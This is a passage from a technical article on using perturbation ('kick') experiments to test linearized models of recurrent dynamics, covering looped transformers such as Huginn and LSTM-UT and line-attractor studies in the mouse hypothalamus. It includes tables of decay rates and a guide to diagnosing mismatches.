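Early suppression also delayed the point at which the answer stopped changing. The control removed a similar amount of movement, so a general slowdown is unlikely to explain the whole loss. But the two early intervals overlap, and Park and Rusch do not report an interval for the difference, so the evidence that the model depends specifically on the oscillation is suggestive but not strong.

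The alternating direction in this experiment came from the run, and the leading mode in the kick experiment came from the Jacobian at the solution. They produce the same kind of motion but may not be the same direction. The two results are compatible whether or not they are, because the Jacobian at the solution applies only near the solution. In practice, damping is better applied late. The rule of Movahedi and colleagues does this to some extent. It starts damping only after the change per step has stopped improving, although that can happen before the answer is right.

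### Kicks to a state that has to keep moving

In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) trained looped transformers to simulate Rule 30, a simple rule that updates a row of 64 binary cells and produces chaotic patterns. Each loop had to advance the row by one update, so a model whose state stopped changing would have failed the task.

With no fixed point to use, Kavuncu and Hafez measured the *leading Lyapunov rate* λ, the average logarithmic growth per step of a tiny error along the model's own run. They also displaced the state by rotating every token's vector by 0.01 radians at one step, then counted the steps until the resulting error halved. An error decaying at the leading rate would halve in (ln 2)/|λ| steps. The table compares the measured halving time with this value for six of their designs, with five training runs each.

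| Design | Leading rate per step | Halving time implied by the rate | Measured halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 90% of the old state | −0.098 | 7.1 | 6 |
| Keeps 50% of the old state | −0.480 | 1.4 | 1 |
| FPRM's scaling | −0.999 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Separate gated memory (LSTM-UT) | −0.039 | 18 | 4 |
| Same, without a forget gate | +0.045 | none; the error grows | 5 |
| Plain loop | +0.039 | none; the error grows | 39 |

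The agreement is good for the three designs whose main state decays. LSTM-UT's error halves over four times faster than its leading rate implies, and in the last two designs the error halves even though the leading rate is positive. These results are consistent because the rotation excites a mixture of directions, most of which may decay quickly, while the leading rate describes the direction that decays most slowly or grows. For the two designs with separate memory, the measured error also excludes what the memory has stored. A short halving time after an arbitrary displacement is therefore poor evidence that every direction is stable.

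In the version with FPRM's scaling, a tiny error shrinks by about 63% per step, the fastest decay in the study. But on sudokus, FPRM can have an oscillating mode that lasts for dozens of steps, so the architecture alone evidently doesn't determine how long a displacement lasts.

Kavuncu and Hafez also tried rotations of 0.6 radians, large enough to corrupt the row of cells. Of the damaged runs, 94.0% with FPRM's scaling resumed correct Rule 30 updates, compared with 7.7% with the plain loop. Because they resumed from a wrong row, which never turns back into the right one, their distance from the control run can stay large even after the updates are correct again.

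### When an oscillation becomes self-sustaining

In some looped transformers, the oscillation never dies out. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained 15 small networks to decide whether a number was positive or negative and to hold the decision after the evidence disappeared. All reached 100% accuracy, but their fixed points responded differently as the evidence against a stored decision grew.

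In one network, a complex pair of eigenvalues reached the unit circle at 0.9886 ± 0.1504i, which corresponds to one rotation in about 42 steps. Beyond this threshold, the fixed point still existed but was unstable, and nearby states kept moving within a limited region. They switched to the other decision only when the evidence was about 29% stronger than at the threshold, so the eigenvalues showed when the fixed point lost stability but not when the decision changed.

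In other networks, the stable point merged with a saddle and both vanished, leaving a slow passage like the ghost described earlier. Kim derived a relation between the slow eigenvalue λ just before the merger and the number of steps τ needed to get through the passage at the same distance after it. Close to the merger, τ(1 − λ) should approach π in every such network. Across seven networks, it averaged 3.146, with a standard deviation of 0.017. The slow eigenvalue before the merger can therefore predict the delay after it, but the derivation needs the curvature of the update as well as its Jacobian.

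This relation did not hold in the network with the complex pair. Training produced both kinds of network from the same architecture, so an experimenter has to find out which kind a network is before predicting what a large displacement will do.

### The spectral radius and the response to a kick

Many studies of looped transformers report only the *spectral radius*, the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues. Li computed it for 30 prompts in Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter language model, after 32 steps. The mean was 1.064, but the radius exceeded 1 for only 9 prompts. A displacement that grew by a factor of 1.064 at every step would be about seven times larger after 32 steps. The effect of noise on Huginn's state, however, shrank on average to 0.892 of its size at each step, as reported earlier. Both figures can be right because the second is an average over directions.

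Growth in one direction also doesn't necessarily change the output much. In Li's tests, two runs of Huginn from independently chosen starting states ended with the same most likely word at 98.9% of text positions.

Li tested a permanent change in a second language model, Recurrent-Llama, by rounding some of its weights to lower precision and running the altered and original models from the same state. The distance between their states came within 1% of its final value after 4 steps and stayed there, which is consistent with the fixed point having moved. The effect of a single displacement from a stable fixed point would have faded to zero, but the rounded weights push the state away from the original run at every step.

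For models that do settle, *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) reports a spectral radius below 1 at every converged state in tests on sudokus. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because runs seldom converge to a point that repels them. A more informative result is that removing the final normalization step's contribution from the Jacobian at the same states raised the spectral radius substantially. The normalization therefore helps displacements decay, as well as keeping the state from growing without limit.

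Some designs guarantee decay in only part of the update. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) discusses a recurrence whose linear part always has a spectral radius below 1, and reports a trained model that gives useful answers without reaching a fixed point. The linear part had a spectral radius of 0.90 in all of Kim's networks, but in some of them an eigenvalue of the full Jacobian reached or crossed the unit circle. Predicting the effect of a displacement therefore requires the Jacobian of the whole update, including attention and normalization.

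## What agreement and disagreement show

Calculus settles some kick experiments before anyone runs them. Take a differentiable network at an exact fixed point h\*, a direction r and a fixed number of steps k. By the chain rule, the derivative of k successive updates is a product of k Jacobians, and because the control run never leaves h\*, all of them equal J. A kick of size s therefore produces

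Fᵏ(h\* + sr) − h\* = s Jᵏr + terms that shrink faster than s.

If the displacement is small enough, the network's response will match the linear prediction as closely as the experimenter likes. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights, and of a trained one that fails its task. According to this objection, agreement confirms only that the analyst computed the Jacobian correctly, included the whole state and switched off dropout. It can't support an explanation of how the network works, because a network that works differently would match its own linear prediction just as well.

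The objection is right about very small kicks at exact fixed points, which is why the remainder test can check the code. But the guarantee is only that, for any given number of steps, the linearized prediction is accurate if the kick is small enough. Over more steps, the same kick can depart from the prediction. For example, the unit h(t+1) = tanh(h(t)) has an eigenvalue of 1 at zero, so the linearized model predicts that a kick will keep its size forever. Every kick actually shrinks, though smaller ones shrink more slowly. A kick of 0.1 loses half its size in about 450 steps, and a kick of 0.01 does so in about 45,000.

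The relevant test displaces the state about as far as real inputs do and runs for the length of the task. The chain rule does not guarantee that the linearized and full dynamics agree under these conditions, so if they do, we learn something about the trained network.

Agreement is also informative at a slow point, where the control run moves and the chain rule no longer guarantees a prediction based on a single J. If that prediction still holds, J changes little over the distance the network drifts. Agreement after further input is informative too, because a Jacobian computed at zero input leaves out, for example, the effect of "not" on the next word.

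The guarantee disappears altogether when the Jacobian comes from a model of some other system.

### Models fitted to part of a circuit

Neuroscientists cannot differentiate a brain's update, so they record some of its neurons, fit a model to the recordings and analyse the model's eigenvalues. The chain rule guarantees that the model's Jacobian predicts the model's response to a small perturbation, but not the circuit's, so perturbing the circuit is a real test of the Jacobian.

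In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) fitted such models to two simulated circuits whose equations they knew. Each circuit had 500 neurons and accumulated an input signal over time. One was an approximate line attractor. Its slowest mode had a time constant of 1,000τ, where τ is the time constant of a single neuron, and its other modes had time constants of 1.25τ. The other was a *feedforward chain*, which passes activity from one stage to the next. Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables.

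Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both had a single slow direction. A common measure, the *line attractor score*, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two longest time constants. Earlier studies took a score above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the slowest mode in each lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. The true scores are about 9.6 for the line attractor and 0 for the chain.

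In its simplest form, the chain obeys

τ dzⱼ₊₁/dt = −zⱼ₊₁ + zⱼ,

where zⱼ is the activity of stage j. No stage excites itself or an earlier stage, so every eigenvalue of the connectivity matrix is zero and every mode has the time constant τ. The chain nevertheless holds a memory for about 500τ, because a signal takes about τ to pass each stage. After a kick of size 1 to the first stage, stage j has activity

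(t/τ)ʲ⁻¹ e^(−t/τ) / (j − 1)!,

which peaks at (j − 1)τ. These activities add up to almost exactly 1 until the signal nears the end of the chain. A readout that sums the stages therefore stays constant while the activity of every stage rises and falls.

Goldman (2007) proposed this kind of memory in *Integration as sequence detection in a feedforward neural integrator* and warned that it can be hard to recognize, since each recorded neuron may respond to a mixture of stages. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) describes networks that have recurrent connections but still function as chains.

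The fitted model fails because five variables can form a chain of only five stages, which holds a memory for about 5τ. To reproduce anything slower, the model needs an eigenvalue close to 1. Qian and colleagues prove a related result for chains driven by noise. If the number of recorded neurons stays fixed while the chain gets longer, the fitted model approaches a short chain whose first neuron sustains its own activity. In the real circuit, that neuron receives input from unrecorded stages, but the fitted model represents this input as coming from the neuron itself.

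Adding hidden variables would help, but researchers usually choose the smallest number that explains most of the variance, which for these two circuits would be at most two. Circuits other than chains can cause the same problem. Networks with two or three strong connectivity patterns also had all eigenvalues at zero, but models fitted to their recordings had one or two spurious slow directions. For nonlinear networks, the fitted models could also have stable fixed points and oscillations that the circuit lacked.

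The method recovers real line attractors, at least when the connectivity is symmetric and the slow direction involves many neurons. But the fitted time constant can be far too short. With a slow eigenvalue of 0.999, other eigenvalues of 0.2 and 5% of the neurons recorded, the proof's lower bound on the fitted time constant is about 32τ, while the true value is 1,000τ. So a displacement that lasts 30 times longer than predicted would show that the fitted time constant is wrong, but it would not rule out the line attractor.

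Dinc and colleagues used a simple model with two stable states to analyse how this kind of error depends on the number of recorded neurons. When the recording covers only a small part of the network, the error in the fitted growth rate is proportional to the memory's time scale divided by the square root of the number of recorded neurons. A memory that lasts ten times as long therefore requires recording a hundred times as many neurons for the same error.

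### Kicks that tell a chain from a line attractor

A shorter version of the study, *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, gives the equations of both circuits, so one can work out how each would respond to a displacement of its state. The chain circuit has extra connections of strength 0.5 from every stage to the last. The last stage therefore collects a running total and is much more active than the others.

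The table shows the amount of the slow mode for the line attractor and the activity of the last stage for the chain, both after kicks of size 1.

| Time after kick | Line attractor, slow eigenvector | Chain, first stage | Chain, middle stage | Chain, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10τ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
| 200τ | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
| 400τ | 0.67 | 0.50 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
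| 600τ | 0.55 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The persistence of a kick's effect is not enough to identify the line attractor. Over the first 400τ, the chain retains the full effect of a kick to its first stage, while the line attractor loses a third. The chain's memory is better distinguished by its dependence on which stage is kicked and its abrupt end once the signal passes the last stage.

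The most useful test is to displace the last stage of the chain. That stage dominates the recordings, so the fitted model's slow direction should lie close to it. The model predicts that a displacement in this direction will persist, but it decays in the real chain within a few τ.

The full linear response predicts every column of the table exactly, since both circuits are linear. The eigenvalue alone predicts that any kick to the chain will shrink to less than 0.001 of its size by 10τ, which is true only of a kick to the last stage. The expansion in modes also fails, because the chain has only one right eigenvector, its last stage, and one left eigenvector, its first. These are perpendicular, so no rescaling can make their dot product 1, as the expansion requires.

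After a kick to the first stage, the projection onto the left eigenvector decays as e^(−t/τ), exactly as the eigenvalue predicts. An experimenter who measured only this projection would report perfect agreement and miss a memory that lasts 500 times longer.

Computed eigenvalues may not help either. According to the shorter paper, a change of size ε in the connectivity can move the eigenvalues of a d-stage chain from zero to a magnitude of about ε^(1/d). With 500 stages, even double-precision rounding of about 10⁻¹⁶ can produce eigenvalues of magnitude 0.93. These would suggest a time constant of around 14τ, which matches neither the true time constant nor the duration of the memory. Repeatedly multiplying the kick by J avoids this problem.

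A gradual decay in the output doesn't rule out a chain. Goldman found that uniformly weak connections make the stored value decay exponentially. If every connection in a simple chain is 1% too weak, the sum of its stages decays with a time constant of 100τ, the same as a line attractor with an eigenvalue of 0.99. Displacing the state at several stages would still distinguish the two circuits.

In an animal, the experimenter may be able to kick only the recorded neurons. If the chain's stages are spread at random over all 500 neurons, a kick to 25 of them excites every stage a little. A kick of length 1 that follows the last stage's pattern as closely as those 25 neurons allow has a component of only about 0.22 along it, and the other stages later push the last stage's activity to around 0.5 in either direction. The response persists, but its sign can be wrong. A kick to the same neurons perpendicular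 to the apparent slow pattern can have an equally large lasting effect in the chain but would have none in a symmetric line attractor, so this second kick is the better test for distinguishing the two.

### Perturbing proposed line attractors in animals

Two studies of the mouse hypothalamus, a brain region involved in social behaviour, tested fitted line attractors by directly changing neural activity. Both used a model that switches between several linear systems depending on the state.

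In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024), male mice with their heads held still watched other mice fight. The fitted model had a slow direction and a faster one. After removing the fighting mice, the researchers used light to activate the five neurons that contributed most to one of these directions, in two-second pulses with 20 seconds between them.

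Pulses to the slow neurons added up. Activity decayed slowly after each pulse but stayed above its earlier level, until the effect saturated after the third. Pulses to the fast neurons pushed activity away from the line, and it returned close to where it had been. In another experiment, the researchers first moved activity along the line and then pushed it off. Activity returned to the new position instead of the original baseline. This is good evidence that the circuit can hold more than one value.

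These results also make it unlikely that the slow activity copies a slowly changing input from elsewhere, because the experimenters supplied the input themselves. The activity could still depend on a loop through another brain region. Activating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither direction had no effect along either. This counts against a chain whose stages are spread at random over the whole population, because almost any neuron in such a chain would affect the slow output. A chain confined to the slow neurons remains possible.

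The evidence about the decay rate is less direct. The slow time constants ranged from about 50 to 200 seconds, so between 67% and 90% of a displacement should remain after 20 seconds. The observed persistence loosely fits this range. Across eight animals, the time constant fitted while the mice watched the fights correlated strongly with the response of other slow neurons to later stimulation (r² = 0.87). Mice with slower fitted dynamics therefore had stronger connections among these neurons, but this does not test whether each displacement decayed at its predicted rate.

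In simulations by Vinograd and colleagues, networks with the measured density of connections could reproduce the persistence only if the connections acted over about 20 seconds. If the brain works this way, part of the memory is in slow chemical signals that the recordings do not include. The recorded activity would then be an incomplete state, like an LSTM's hidden vector without its cell vector.

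In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) used light to briefly inhibit hypothalamic neurons in three freely moving female mice during mating. Activity left the proposed line and returned when the inhibition ended. A model fitted without data from the inhibition periods or the 20 seconds after each one still predicted the return. Because the inhibition pushed activity away from the line, this result supports the fast part of the model but provides little evidence about persistence along the line.

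Including perturbations in the data used for fitting can also help distinguish between mechanisms. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) simulated three proposed mechanisms for decisions: decay to a single point, a line attractor, and two stable states. All three can produce the same observed trajectories. With pulses in the data, a linear model recovered the first two mechanisms but merged the two stable states into one, while a nonlinear model recovered all three. These pulses set a variable to a new value, whereas kicks add to its old one.

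In the system with two stable states, recovery of the true dynamics rose from near chance without pulses to near perfect with about 600. Varying the size of the pulses helped more than varying their timing. Tolle and colleagues also found that models reconstructed recordings they had already seen almost perfectly, even when their dynamics were wrong. A model's accuracy when run forward from an initial state alone closely matched how well it had recovered the dynamics, so this accuracy is the better measure to report.

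### Diagnosing a mismatch

The way a kick experiment's results differ from the linear model's predictions often suggests a cause. The table lists setup errors first because a wrong Jacobian can produce mismatches similar to those from most of the other problems.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong response even to very small kicks | wrong or transposed Jacobian, incomplete state, or randomness left on | run the remainder test on one update, in double precision |
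| Decay too fast only for large kicks | curvature | halve the kick repeatedly and see whether the rate approaches the prediction |
| Growth at first, then decay | overlapping modes in a non-normal network | compare the whole curve with Jᵗδ |
| Constant drift in both runs | residual at a slow point | subtract the control run, then search for a slower point |
| Fast decay followed by a slow tail | some slow mode in the kick, or curvature that moves the state along the line | halve the kick and measure the tail |
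| Difference settles at a large value | the runs have reached different attractors | run both until they stop, then repeat with a smaller kick |
| Output holds steady, then collapses | a signal travelling along a chain | kick later stages and see whether the memory gets shorter |
| State decays correctly but the output is wrong | error in the readout calculation, or a changed response to the next input | compare the output with w·Jᵗδ without input, then do the four-run comparison |

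Finding the cause of the slow tail requires measuring it at two kick sizes. Suppose a kick of 0.1 along a fast direction leaves a tail of 0.002. If a kick of 0.05 leaves 0.001, the tail is proportional to the kick and the direction was slightly wrong. Subtracting the direction's slow component, measured with the left eigenvector, should remove the tail. If the smaller kick leaves 0.0005, the tail is proportional to the square of the kick. In that case, curvature has moved the stored value, and no correction to the eigenvector will remove the tail at both sizes. A tail that stays the same at every size probably comes from rounding or a mismatch between the runs.

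Early growth in the displacement can also have more than one cause. If the linear prediction Jᵗδ doesn't account for the growth, repeating the test with a smaller displacement will usually show whether the original one had pushed the state into a region where nearby states separate.

If the network jumps to another attractor, the displacement was too large for a local test. But if inputs in the task can displace the state that far, the failure still belongs in the report, because the linear model cannot describe how the network responds to them.

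### Three separate conclusions

The narrowest conclusion from agreement is that the linearization is accurate at the points, displacement sizes and durations tested. Displacements that match the sizes and durations in the task can establish this directly. They do not show that the linearization is accurate for other inputs or untested parts of the line.

An accurate linearization doesn't show that the network uses a particular mode. In the looped models of Park and Rusch, the oscillation decayed much as predicted, yet removing it near the solution didn't change the answer. Similarly, Vinograd and colleagues saw no obvious change in behaviour when they activated the slow neurons, so their experiment supports a persistent state but doesn't show what the animal does with it.

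To establish that a network uses a mode, an experimenter has to show that real inputs change the mode's amplitude and that changing the amplitude alters the output in the predicted way. One good test is to take two runs that store different values and replace the slow component of the first run's state with that of the second. If the slow mode carries the stored value, the first run should then give the second run's answer. As a control, the experimenter makes equally large changes in other directions. Removing a whole subspace throughout the run can show that the task needs something in that subspace, but not which mode it needs.

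To support a claim about the whole mechanism, an experimenter needs to rule out alternatives that make the same predictions so far. For a proposed line attractor, these include a chain and a curve with a few widely spaced stable points. No finite run can exclude every alternative. Ságodi and colleagues prove that if states on a slow manifold move at a speed of at most η, a change of at most η to the equations would turn the manifold into an exact continuous attractor. At 0.0001 per step, a state moves no more than 0.02 in 200 steps, so a measurement with an error of 0.02 cannot distinguish the slow manifold from an exact attractor. The claim should therefore include the duration of the test.

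The explanation also has to account for the network's behaviour on the task. A simplified model containing only the proposed mechanism should perform the task from the inputs alone and make the same mistakes as the network on new examples. The experimenter has to compare their answers example by example, because models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's simpler model with fading modifiers was almost as accurate as their GRU, but the two would disagree on about 8.5% of reviews if their errors never coincided.
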